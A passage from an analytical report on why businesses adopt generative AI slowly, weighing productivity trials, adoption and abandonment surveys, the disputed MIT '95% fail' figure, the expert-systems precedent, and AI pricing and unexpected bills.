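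Some researchers think that vendors are selling the wrong design for most other business work. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, argue that typical tasks inside companies follow explicit rules and depend on stored facts, and that a language model is a bad place to keep either. If the right answer depends on stored facts that are missing from the text a model is given, a model that sees only that text must sometimes be wrong. For example, two customers may send identical refund requests when only one of them bought the item recently enough to qualify. No model, however large, can answer both correctly from the message alone.

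Singh and colleagues propose using a small language model only to extract the relevant details from the text. A database then supplies the stored facts, and an ordinary program applies the rule. If the program and the database are correct, the system's error rate cannot exceed the small model's extraction error rate. Checking would also take less work, because a firm can test a fixed program once, and staff then have to check only the extraction.

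The proof supports only part of the position. It compares this design with a small model that never consults a database, but many products now look up a customer's records before they answer, and they avoid the error floor too. The remaining argument is that fixed programs are easier to audit than a language model that chooses which records to look up and what to do with them. That is plausible, but the proof does not address it. If the argument is right, the models are good enough for much office work, but the products built around them are not. That would still be product failure, but vendors could fix it without better models.

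### Trials that measure time

Tests of what AI can do alone leave out the people who use it. Measuring the time a tool saves requires a trial that randomly assigns who uses it or which tasks they use it for. Asking users is much cheaper but can be badly misleading.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. They randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so a good part of their effort went into reading code that they then threw away.

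The sample was small, the programmers knew their projects unusually well, and the tools date from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about the products on sale now. The gap between how long people think a task took and how long it actually took is likely to persist as the tools change. The trial suggests that people who report personal gains in surveys such as McKinsey's may actually have been slowed down. If the hypothetical firm had asked its staff how much time the assistant saved, they might have reported the 1.5 hours and left out the half hour of checking.

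Results have been more favourable for office work. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied about 7,000 workers for six months and gave half of them an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Regular users spent a few hours less on email each week, but about the same time in meetings. The time saved on email is far more than the 1.5 hours a month at the hypothetical firm, so that example may be too pessimistic about people who use an assistant regularly. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the assistant. The trial also measured how long people spent in their inbox but not how good their replies were, so less time on email may not mean more work done.

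AI tools now change faster than researchers can run trials. METR, the AI evaluation group that also ran the trial with the 16 programmers, compared two AI models in its 2026 pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much time either model saves. It does show that, on this task, a careful trial of Opus 4.6 would describe a product well behind Fable 5. The task also suited AI well, since participants could measure their success by timing the program.

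### What non-users say

Most firms without AI say they do not need it. Interviewers for the earlier of two UK government surveys reached 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, according to Technopolis Group, one of that survey's two contractors. Sixteen percent used AI, 5% planned to, and 80% did neither. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that 71% cited the lack of an identified need as a barrier and 51% saw AI as irrelevant to their operations. If both percentages refer to the same firms, at least a fifth had found no use for AI but did not consider it irrelevant.

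Smaller British surveys point to other obstacles. Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* (2026) draws on an online survey of people involved in technology decisions at 1,320 firms with fewer than 250 employees. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% of them used AI regularly and 6% had made it part of daily work across the business, with cost, skills and trust holding the rest back. Quinn's *YouGov Poll Reveals Most UK SMEs Still Holding Back on AI* reports that fewer than a third of more than 1,000 decision-makers at small and medium-sized firms used AI, although 86% were familiar with it.

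"We have no need for it" can mean two things. The product may not fit the business, for example if a roofing company with six employees has very few documents for AI to write. Or the owner may not know what the product can do, and people rarely feel a need for something they cannot picture using. YouGov's 86% does not show which is more common. Someone familiar with AI may have read about it or asked a chatbot for a recipe, and an owner would not learn from either whether AI could reconcile the firm's accounts.

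An experiment could help show whether non-users lack information about AI products or the products don't fit their work. Researchers would randomly give some non-users a free licence and some training for a few months, others only a description of what similar firms do with AI, and the rest nothing. If the description alone led many firms to buy and keep the product, those firms had lacked information. If firms tried the free licence and let it lapse, the product did not fit. A cheaper method is to compare non-users with adopters of the same size in the same trade. Where most adopters have kept the product and use it more each year, non-users who say they have no need for it seem more likely to lack information.

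The UK surveys offer an indirect test, because many firms changed their minds about using AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April 2026 and 50 longer follow-up interviews. AI use had doubled to 32%. A year earlier, 21% of firms had been using AI or planning to. If the two samples are comparable, at least 11% of all firms were using AI in 2026 after neither using it nor planning to a year earlier. That is about one in seven of the firms that had no plans to use it, and the share is higher if some of the planners never started.

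Their businesses are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. Either the products improved or the owners learned more about them, so for these firms "no need" did not reflect a lasting mismatch. The other six in seven may still be right that AI has little to offer them. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) puts use among real estate firms at 45%. The 2025 survey put it at 21% for finance and real estate together, although the two categories do not match exactly. Much of an estate agent's writing is short descriptions of properties the agent has just visited, so AI drafts are quick to check, which may help explain the high figure.

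### Product failure or a moving target

The case for product failure does not assume that buyers are ignorant or slow. In November 2026, no model met Epoch's employee standard, and even the best agent failed on almost 59% of the freelance projects. Since nobody can tell beforehand which results will be bad, staff have to check all of them, which can cost more than the tool saves. Firms that use AI heavily for code and lightly for everything else are behaving as one would expect if the product is good enough only where checking is quick. Reorganising the firm will not help if a person still has to check the output line by line.

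However, the evidence for product failure goes out of date soon after publication. In January 2026, The Washington Post (2026) quoted a researcher on the Remote Labor Index who said that models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs". The index's record has risen from 2.5% at launch to 41.3%. The UK government finished its survey interviews on 21 April, when the record was no higher than 4.17%, and published the results at the end of October. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a score about ten times as high. The firms in the survey were judging products much weaker than today's best models, so a firm may have been right to turn down AI in 2025 but be wrong to do so now.

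This reply is strong for work that a firm can hand over whole, with a clear brief and a result that somebody can judge in a few minutes. It is weaker for the typical adopter, who uses an ordinary assistant to write and look things up rather than paying an agent up to $150 per project. For that use, progress on the index shows what the next product might do but doesn't measure the value of the current licence. Epoch's November test also shows that the newest models can win many more freelance projects and still fall short on an employee's work.

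Spending has grown much less than capability. The best score on the index roughly quadrupled in July, while the median Ramp customer's spending per employee grew by less than 50% between Ramp's June report and October. A delay of a few months is easy to explain, since firms need time to notice and try a better product. But if agents come to do accounts and purchasing well enough that the work needs only a quick check, and most firms still barely use them a year or two later, product quality will no longer be a good explanation for weak uptake.

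## What happens after the trial

Firms learn most about a product by using it, so what they do after a trial is evidence that no benchmark can supply. Many firms don't buy after a trial, whether the product category is failing or at an early stage. In a failing category, the firms that did buy also gradually stop using the product, whereas in an early-stage category they use it more while sellers work out what the other firms wanted.

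The number of firms running trials is a poor guide to how large a market will become. If the rates stay constant, the number of customers eventually settles at

customers = firms trying each year × share that buy ÷ share of customers that leave each year

Suppose 100 firms a year try each of two products. If 20% buy the first and 10% of its customers leave each year, it eventually levels off at 200 customers. If 60% buy the second and half of its customers leave each year, it levels off at 120. The first product ends up with more customers even though 80% of its trials fail, and its lead in sales grows if the firms that stay keep buying more.

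Vendors seldom publish the share of customers that leave. Anthropic's filing gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, but rapid growth in a few accounts can offset many departures. If ten customers had paid $1 each and nine left, the figure would still be 900% if the tenth now paid $90.

### The claim that 95% of organisations got no return

The best-known figure about failed trials comes from Project NANDA, a group that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops technical standards for AI agents. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that businesses had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting no return. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

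Estrada (2025) brought the claim to a wide audience in *MIT report*, a Fortune article with a headline about 95% of pilots failing. Three days later Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, blamed the claim for a sharp fall in technology shares. By then it had changed from a claim about organisations without a return to one about failed pilots, which are not the same thing.

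The only numbers in the document that come near the headline are in a chart of how far organisations got with two kinds of tool:

| Share of organisations | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, says in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* that several readings of the MIT report turned up no other basis for the 95% figure. Werbach also points out that the researchers' list of interview questions included one on measurable returns, but they never published the answers.

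The 5% is a share of all the organisations in the chart, 80% of which never piloted a task-specific tool. Of those that did, one in four succeeded. Wiblin (2026), who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, compares the headline to calling people's marriages failures when most of them have never been on a date. The document is inconsistent about what the 5% refers to. In its summary it is the share of pilots that earn millions, further on it is the share of custom tools that reach production, and in a list of myths it is the share of enterprises with AI in their workflows at scale.

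The test of success was also demanding. Challapally and colleagues explain under the chart that a task-specific tool counted only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". A tool that broke even or was about to produce gains would fail this test, so failing it does not mean that a tool had "no return".

An appendix describes a different test, which requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable results and measures returns six months after the pilot. The researchers concede there that six months may be too short. It would be for the hypothetical firm, which six months after installing its assistant would have recovered $24,000 of the $100,000 it spent on integration. The firm would look like a failure, although the purchase pays for itself in 25 months.

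The headline also leaves out chatbots, which 40% of the organisations had successfully implemented. Challapally and colleagues set these aside because they mainly make individuals more productive and have no visible effect on profits. Wiblin replies that a competently run firm ought to be able to profit when its staff get more done. That is reasonable in principle, but most of McKinsey's respondents reported personal gains and few saw any effect on profit, which suggests that many firms don't manage it. The researchers were right to distinguish personal gains from company gains, but they should not have counted personal gains as nothing.

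### How much the critics can rescue

The critics' preferred success rate of one in four is no more reliable than the original 5%. If the chart rests on the 52 interviews, as seems likely, 5% means two or three organisations, and three out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The one-in-four figure comes from the ten or so organisations that ran a pilot. Three successes out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 65%, so it would be a mistake to replace "95% fail" with "a quarter succeed". Both ranges also assume a random sample, but the researchers talked to whoever was willing to discuss AI with them.

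Wiblin's summary contains the kind of error it criticizes. It states that over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used tools such as ChatGPT. In the text of *The GenAI Divide*, 90% is the share of companies where some workers did so, although a chart beside the text doesn't clearly distinguish the two measures.

Another part of the document conflicts with the one-in-four figure. Tools that organisations developed with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools they built themselves about 33%. Any mix of the two gives an overall rate of at least about 33%, which is higher than one in four. Either "deployment" is an easier test than "successful implementation" or the figures come from different data. The trade publication BigDATAwire complains that the researchers barely explain how they calculated their headline number.

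According to Wiblin, all four researchers were developing or selling technology for AI agents, which they concluded firms needed. Some critics have commercial interests too. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich counters the 95% figure with a database of more than 130 published cases in which companies reported gains from AI, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk cutting the time for some documents from weeks to minutes. Raynovich's firm sells access to that database and admits that it collects successes. The database can't refute the 95% figure, since 130 successes in 2,600 attempts would still be a 95% failure rate.

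Werbach's position is the safest. The document does not show that most deployments fail, and its weakness does not show that they succeed.

Organisations in the chart kept 80% of the chatbots they had piloted but only 25% of the task-specific tools, a gap wide enough to take seriously even in a small sample. The interviews suggest why. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a tool for analysing contracts, but the lawyer kept going back to ChatGPT to draft because the specialised tool produced rigid summaries that were hard to adjust. Users complained that such tools did not learn from corrections and needed the same background explained every time. When asked what stopped pilots from growing, they most often named unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by output quality.

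The lawyer's firm would appear in a survey as having abandoned an AI project, but it also used generative AI regularly. A dropped project therefore need not mean that generative AI has lost a buyer, and some of the money that leaves specialised tools goes to general ones. The evidence is also old by now, since the interviews ended in June 2025, four months before the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of projects.

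### How many projects firms abandon

Larger surveys also report many abandoned projects. S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe. In one year, the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42%. Respondents said their organisations scrapped an average of 46% of projects between the proof of concept (a small test of whether an idea works) and broad use.

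In the same survey, the share of organisations actively investing in AI that used generative AI across the whole organisation rose from 13% to 27% in a year. That combination is what one would expect if firms had started many more projects, kept some and dropped the rest. Satisfaction slipped a little. The share seeing a positive effect on their revenue goals fell from 81% to 76%, and on managing costs from 79% to 74%. Of respondents whose organisations had invested in generative AI, 46% could not name a single objective on which it had had a strong positive effect.

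S&P's next survey round had similar results. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) report that many projects linger in limited deployment, although respondents think most projects deliver value. The lingering projects have neither failed nor spread, so a survey that asks only about abandonment will miss them.

Gartner (2024) predicted that firms would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* later put the actual share at 50% or more. Both give the same four causes in the same order: poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs and unclear business value. Gartner may have measured these causes and confirmed its prediction, but the match makes the list weak evidence about why projects fail.

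Vendors' surveys disagree widely. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) dates from November, and attributes the abandoned projects to unclear business value. In June, *AI Rollback* (2026) had reported a survey by CambrianEdge.ai in which 18% of organisations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives. SnapLogic sells software for connecting systems, and CambrianEdge.ai, whose survey stresses poor collaboration between staff and AI, also has something to sell. But even honest surveys would differ this much, because they count different things:

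| Source | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | Organisations that piloted a task-specific tool without successfully implementing one | 75% of those that ran a pilot |
| S&P Global | Companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production | 42% |
| S&P Global | Projects scrapped between proof of concept and broad use | 46% on average |
| Gartner | Generative AI projects abandoned after proof of concept | At least 50% |
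| SnapLogic | Enterprises that have abandoned agentic AI projects | 54% |
| *AI Rollback* | Organisations that abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives | 18% |

Figures that count firms are especially misleading because a firm that tries more projects is more likely to have dropped one, which makes the keenest adopters look the least successful. If each project has a 25% chance of being abandoned, the chance that a firm has abandoned at least one is 25% with one project, 58% with three and 94% with ten. SnapLogic's 54% would be unremarkable if the typical enterprise had tried three projects, each with slightly less than a 25% chance of being abandoned.

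IT departments, which ought to be the most capable buyers, also report setbacks. Gartner (2026) surveyed IT infrastructure leaders, who reported that AI failed most often at repairing systems automatically and managing workflows through agents. This was usually because they had expected more than the tools could reliably do in complex, unpredictable operations. Of those who had setbacks, 38% blamed lasting skills gaps. Gartner treats excessive expectations as a management fault. A vendor that encouraged them would share the blame, but in either case the tool did not do the job the buyer wanted.

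### Ordinary IT projects

Ordinary IT projects also fail often. The Standish Group, a research firm, reported in 1994 that companies cancelled 31% of software projects and finished only 16% on time, on budget and with all the planned features. Other researchers have criticised its methods, and later estimates are lower. *A Replicated Survey of IT Software Project Failures* (El Emam and Koru, 2008) put cancellations at about 16% in 2005 and 12% in 2007. Between 26% and 34% of projects were either cancelled or delivered but judged unsuccessful.

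Generative AI projects appear to fail more often than IT projects, with about half abandoned. But an IT project normally enters the statistics only once a firm has approved it and given it a budget, while an AI project enters them as soon as someone has built a proof of concept. Suppose a firm tests ten ideas, drops five after the test, approves the other five and later cancels one of those. The failure rate would be one in five by the IT surveys' method and six in ten by S&P's method for AI projects. Because the same behaviour could produce both sets of figures, the gap between them is not good evidence that AI projects are unusually prone to fail. Whether they are remains unclear, since nobody seems to have counted abandoned proofs of concept for ordinary software in the same way.

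Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects and found that a sixth of them had an average cost overrun of 200%. A firm that stops a chatbot pilot after three months loses very little by comparison.

### When a high failure rate is sensible

A pilot is worth running when

chance of success × value of a success > cost of the pilot

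If the assistant works as hoped, the hypothetical firm gains $48,000 a year. Over three years that is $144,000, which leaves $44,000 after the integration cost. If the firm isn't sure the assistant will save those hours, it can find out for about $5,000 by giving 20 people a licence for three months and a few paid hours each to learn the tool. The pilot is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 11%, so the firm could sensibly run such pilots even if almost nine in ten failed.

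Skipping the pilot would be much worse. Suppose one tool in four works and the other three save nothing. A firm that installed a tool for everyone without a pilot would have a one-in-four chance of gaining $44,000 and a three-in-four chance of losing the $100,000 integration cost, for an average loss of $64,000. With a pilot first, it would gain $6,000 on average.

This defence applies only to cheap pilots. A $20,000 pilot would need a 45% chance of success to be worth running. At $50,000, the price of the lawyer's contract tool, a pilot would not be worth running even if it were certain to succeed. Firms that build a custom agent as their "pilot" can easily spend $50,000, and their failures are much harder to excuse. S&P's respondents rated cost as the worst-performing measure of their AI projects, which suggests that many of the pilots were not cheap.

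*The MIT Nanda "Gen AI Divide" report is misleading*, from the vendor Paid, applies the same logic to software engineers. An engineer who spends two weeks testing a type of database and decides against it has done the job properly. This argument works well against S&P's 46%, which counts projects, but less well against NANDA's chart, which seems to count organisations. A firm that ran ten pilots and kept one good tool would appear in that chart as a success.

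A pilot is also worth paying for only if it correctly shows whether the tool helps. The hypothetical firm is looking for a net gain of one hour a month per person, out of about 167 working hours, or 0.6%. Nobody would notice a change that small in a three-month test with 20 people. The firm would have to rely on what its staff believed, and the programmers in METR's trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Some of the projects that firms abandoned were therefore probably good, and some that they kept are probably wasting time, so abandonment rates reflect firms' opinions of AI as much as its value.

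Repeated failures may also make later trials less likely to succeed, an effect the formula omits. In S&P's survey, companies with higher failure rates met more resistance from customers and employees. The resistance may have caused the failures, but employees who have seen three tools abandoned are also likely to give the fourth less of a chance.

### What the firms that stay do

Evidence on how long firms keep AI is thin. In a Gartner (2025) survey of leaders, 45% of organisations with mature AI practices kept AI initiatives in production for at least three years, compared with 20% of the least mature. However, a project that had run for three years by June 2025 must have started before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The figures therefore mostly cover older kinds of AI, such as demand forecasting, and show only that lasting use was not guaranteed for those either. Expanding AI beyond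 its first use is also hard. In Gartner's 2026 survey of 1,303 people, 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or put it at the centre of how they work.

The best data on generative AI come from *How Organizations Use AI*, which follows firms that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations that manage their employees' accounts centrally. The number of tokens ChatGPT produced for these customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose nearly fourfold, or about 17% a month, among firms that had signed up by June 2025, so roughly half of the total growth came from existing customers and the rest from new ones.

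Three of the study's five researchers work at OpenAI, which paid the other two, both business school academics, as contractors. The study covers one product, so a firm that moved its heaviest work to a rival would show up only as slower growth. Most importantly, it gives no renewal rate and does not report how many firms left the data by closing their workspaces. If the fourfold figure is the total for everyone who had signed up, as it seems to be, departures reduced it, and the remaining firms' combined use must have grown at least that much. But a few very heavy users could account for most of the increase while many small customers stopped using the product.

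Tokens are also an imperfect measure of use. A newer model that writes longer answers produces more tokens for the same number of questions, and the customer may be no better off. Ordinary chat and similar products accounted for the great majority of the output, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for little, so agents do not explain the increase.

Use accelerated early in 2026 among all customers at once, whether they had joined recently or two years before. If firms had mainly needed time to learn, use would have risen with the time since each firm signed up, and older customers would have accelerated first. Something that affected every customer at once, most likely a better product, seems to have mattered more than experience in those months. The timing supports the view that earlier versions weren't good enough for much of the work, and it suggests that vendors can raise use among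 firms that have already bought. It is weaker evidence for slow learning inside firms, although both could have contributed to the fourfold growth.

Programmers dominated use within the firms less than they dominate business spending. Six months after a typical firm signed up, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of its weekly users, executives about 9%, and finance and marketing about 5% each. The researchers could not classify many users by job title, so the true shares are probably higher. In a given week, more than half of all users wrote documentation or technical text with the product. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in their firm, while executives sent fewer than average. The people who decide whether to renew may therefore have less experience with the product than the staff who depend on it.

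These customers are not typical firms. The study compares American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise with those that did not, and the median buyer had 2,934 employees, against 424 for the others. Larger buyers used it less per employee. Firms that had spent more per employee on selling and administration, which the researchers take as a rough measure of investment in organisation, were more likely to buy. When the researchers excluded technology firms and other research-heavy sectors, the link was half as strong and could have been due to chance.

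### Microsoft's Copilot

ChatGPT Enterprise shows how existing customers behave, but not what share of potential customers buy. Microsoft 365 Copilot gives a better idea of that share. It is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and Microsoft sells it as a paid extra to firms that already have those programs. Microsoft therefore has a sales team and already has a contract and billing relationship with almost every plausible buyer. In January 2026 it told investors that it had 15 million paid Copilot seats, or 3.3% of the just over 450 million paid commercial Microsoft 365 seats. Even if the number of Copilot seats had doubled since then, more than nine in ten Microsoft 365 seats would still be without it.

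Such a low share is hard to blame on buyers not knowing about the product, or on the difficulty of contracting with an unknown start-up. Price is an obvious possible reason, because the firm pays extra for every seat. The share also fits firms' habit of giving a few hundred employees a licence and waiting to see the results. In that case, the useful number would be how many seats a customer holds two years after its first purchase. A customer that went from 300 seats to 3,000 has finished its trial and liked the result. One that still has 300 probably has not found a reason to buy more, and one that renewed only 100 was fairly clearly dissatisfied.

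The low share for Copilot seats and the fourfold rise in ChatGPT tokens don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Together they describe a product category with few committed buyers, who are using it more and more. Both a young category and a niche product bought by enthusiasts would look like that. They would differ only later, when the young category found buyers outside the niche.

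### A category that faded: expert systems

Many companies tried expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s. These systems applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that engineers had drawn from interviews with specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one named XCON to check that customers' orders contained the right parts, and credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Many other large companies built their own, but most of them had lost interest by the early 1990s.

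Gill (1995), in *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?*, traced what had become of commercial systems from the early and middle 1980s. Between 1987 and 1992 firms stopped using most of them, and about a third continued to thrive, which is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the remaining systems every year. The abandoned systems had mostly met their technical and economic goals. Firms stopped using them because users did not accept them, the developers left, finished systems were hard to pass to the people who would maintain them, or management turned to other priorities.

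Upkeep was a particular burden because a rule was correct only as long as the business stayed the same. Digital's engineers had to change about half of XCON's thousands of rules each year. In terms of the adoption rule, much of the integration cost recurred every year. The hypothetical firm could not afford that, since it would lose money if it had to redo its integration every two years.

A category can therefore fade even though its products work, which weakens the argument that generative AI is bound to spread because it tests well. It also suggests that the AI products most at risk are the tools firms build for themselves. These have all the weaknesses of an expert system, because they depend on instructions and connections that go out of date and on a developer who may leave. A general chatbot needs no rules from the customer, and its vendor replaces the model every few months with little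 work for the customer. *The GenAI Divide* reports a deployment rate of 33% for tools built in-house and 67% for those developed with a partner, which is consistent with this. Challapally and colleagues warn, however, that firms which choose a partner may be better at buying and running software.

The comparison is limited because expert systems were expensive to build and each did one narrow job, so a firm could not find a new use for one by typing a different question. Nor did use of the surviving systems spread through firms as ChatGPT has spread across departments. But the growth figures for generative AI cover a much shorter period than Gill's, and an observer in 1985 would also have seen rising investment and satisfied early users. The earliest ChatGPT Enterprise customers in OpenAI's study signed up in January 2024, so its data cover little more than two years, and those firms will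 not reach the five-year mark until 2029. OpenAI and Microsoft could provide earlier evidence by publishing renewal rates for each year's new customers. If a fifth or more of firms left every year, roughly the rate at which firms gave up expert systems, fast growth among the rest would not be enough to show that the category was healthy.

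## Price and integration cost

A firm pays a recurring price to use an AI product and a one-off cost to connect it to the rest of the business. The hypothetical firm now recovers its integration cost in 25 months. Payback would take about 14 months if the vendor halved the $30 licence, and about 12 months if integration cost half as much. Halving the integration cost saves $50,000 once, while halving the licence price saves $36,000 every year, so the licence cut saves more in total after about 17 months. Token prices fell steeply during 2026, which makes it possible to check how much price was deterring buyers, but integration costs are much harder to observe.

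### How vendors charge

A per-seat licence charges a flat monthly fee for each employee. The buyer knows the bill in advance, and the vendor bears the risk of heavy use, which it usually reduces with usage limits. But the buyer also pays for employees who don't use the tool. If only half of the hypothetical firm's 200 employees used the assistant, they would produce $5,000 of value a month, while the licences would cost $6,000. A firm can avoid this loss by buying licences only for keen users, which may be one reason so many firms buy few of them.

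Firms that build AI into their own software usually pay per token, at a higher rate for the text the model writes (output) than for the text they send (input). *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives typical prices for three levels of model. The last column uses these prices to calculate the cost of sending a document of about 7,500 words (10,000 tokens) and receiving a reply of about 750 words (1,000 tokens).

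| Model level | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (the most capable) | $5.00 | $30.00 | 8 cents |
| Middle | $2.00 | $12.00 | 3.2 cents |
| Small | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.3 cents |

Even at the frontier price, the request costs about 2% as much as having an employee spend five minutes checking the reply, which would cost $4.17. For ordinary office writing, token prices therefore matter little compared with the cost of the employee's time.

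Agents can cost far more, because they work in steps and the model normally rereads the whole history of the task at each one. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to that history, then

tokens read = 2,000 × steps × (steps + 1) ÷ 2

At the frontier price, the reading costs about $2 for a 20-step task and about $50 for a 100-step task. Vendors reduce this cost through caching, storing text the model has already processed and charging much less to reuse it. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, the two tasks cost about $0.40 and $6. The longer task still costs 15 times as much, and nobody knows beforehand how many steps an agent will need.

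Microsoft now combines licences with usage charges. According to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, customers with Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, the version for firms with up to 300 seats, pay for extra usage from 1 December 2026 unless the reseller that manages their account switches this off. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month. If a credit costs one cent, that is $40 on top of the licence. The hypothetical firm gains only $20 per person after the licence, so it would lose money if its staff used more than half the limit without saving any extra time.

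Economist Alex Smolin explains the variety of AI pricing plans in *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026). A vendor can't see what customers do with their tokens, so it offers several plans and lets customers choose among them. The plans that suit a profit-seeking vendor are prepaid credits, a minimum monthly commitment in return for cheaper tokens, and a subscription plus a usage fee. Developers mostly pay a plain price per token with no discounts, which Smolin reads as a sign that vendors are putting growth ahead of profit. If that is right, prices could rise later, and a firm that spends $100,000 connecting to one vendor takes on that risk.

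Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to charge business customers only for completed work instead of by the token. That would move the risk of a long or failed run to the vendor. But the vendor and the customer would have to agree on what counts as complete, which is easy for handling a refund request and hard for a market analysis.

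### Bills that buyers did not expect

Metered billing can deter a buyer even when it costs less on average than licences. Suppose 195 of the hypothetical firm's employees use $10 of tokens a month and five enthusiasts use $500 each. The bill is $4,450, or about $22 per person, which is less than the licence. If 15 more people become enthusiasts, the bill rises to $11,800 ($59 per person), which is more than the $10,000 value of the saved hours. The extra usage pays for itself only if each new enthusiast saves about ten more hours a month. Before buying, the finance director does not know whether there will be five enthusiasts or twenty. A manager who approves the purchase will also probably get more blame for an overrun than credit for a saving.

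Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. It had encouraged staff to use them by ranking teams' usage on a leaderboard. According to VentureBeat (2026), the share of its engineers using the tools rose from 32% to 84% within months, and the tools cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, then said the spending was harder to justify without a direct link to useful new features (Fortune, 2026). In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, Willison (2026) writes that he finds the overrun unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have foreseen how popular coding agents would become.

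Uber has since limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An engineer whose time costs $100 an hour would have to save 15 hours a month to justify the full $1,500. By August the company had lowered its cost per token, partly through better caching and a different default model, while the number of employees using the most advanced tools had quadrupled. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, notes that Uber's technology chief did not say whether total usage had gone up or down, so the company's total bill may not have fallen.

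*CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) mentions more extreme cases, including one employee who used over $150,000 of tokens in a month and a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a month. Smaller unexpected bills seem to be common. In June, *Most businesses say they've been caught out by unexpected high AI bills* (Hale, 2026) reported that 82% of businesses had faced an unexpected or unplanned AI bill. By November, over half reported costs significantly higher than expected, according to *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026). Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most firms would need several business days or longer to pause AI use after a cost overrun.

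Stories of frightening AI bills cannot explain why the typical firm uses little AI. Ramp's median customer spends about $16 per employee a month, too little to have had such a bill. The stories may still deter such firms from moving beyond licences to agents, which would deepen their use of AI.

Sellers may benefit from some of the waste. In Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, Ramp's Kharazian argues that Anthropic earns more when customers buy more tokens, so it has a reason to steer them towards expensive models where a cheaper one would do. Another Ramp economist found that one Anthropic model update would triple the token cost of any request containing an image, according to VentureBeat. A firm that sends a fifth of its requests to a frontier model and the rest to a small one pays about 23% of what it would pay to use the frontier model for all of them.

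But it is hard to say how much of the spending on expensive models is waste. Sending the 8-cent request to a small model saves less than 8 cents, so one additional unnoticed error costing $80 cancels the saving on more than 1,000 requests. Licences also give the seller a perverse incentive, since the most profitable customer pays and never logs in. At Uber, the push to use more came from the company's own leaderboard. A vendor that wastes its customers' money can lose them quickly. In *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Kharazian says that billions of dollars of business spending can move between providers when a new model appears.

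### Falling token prices

American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 in early September, a fall of 41%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Phillips reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data peaked at $2.07 in late May and had dropped below $1 by late October. Ramp's average then fell by another 21% in a month.

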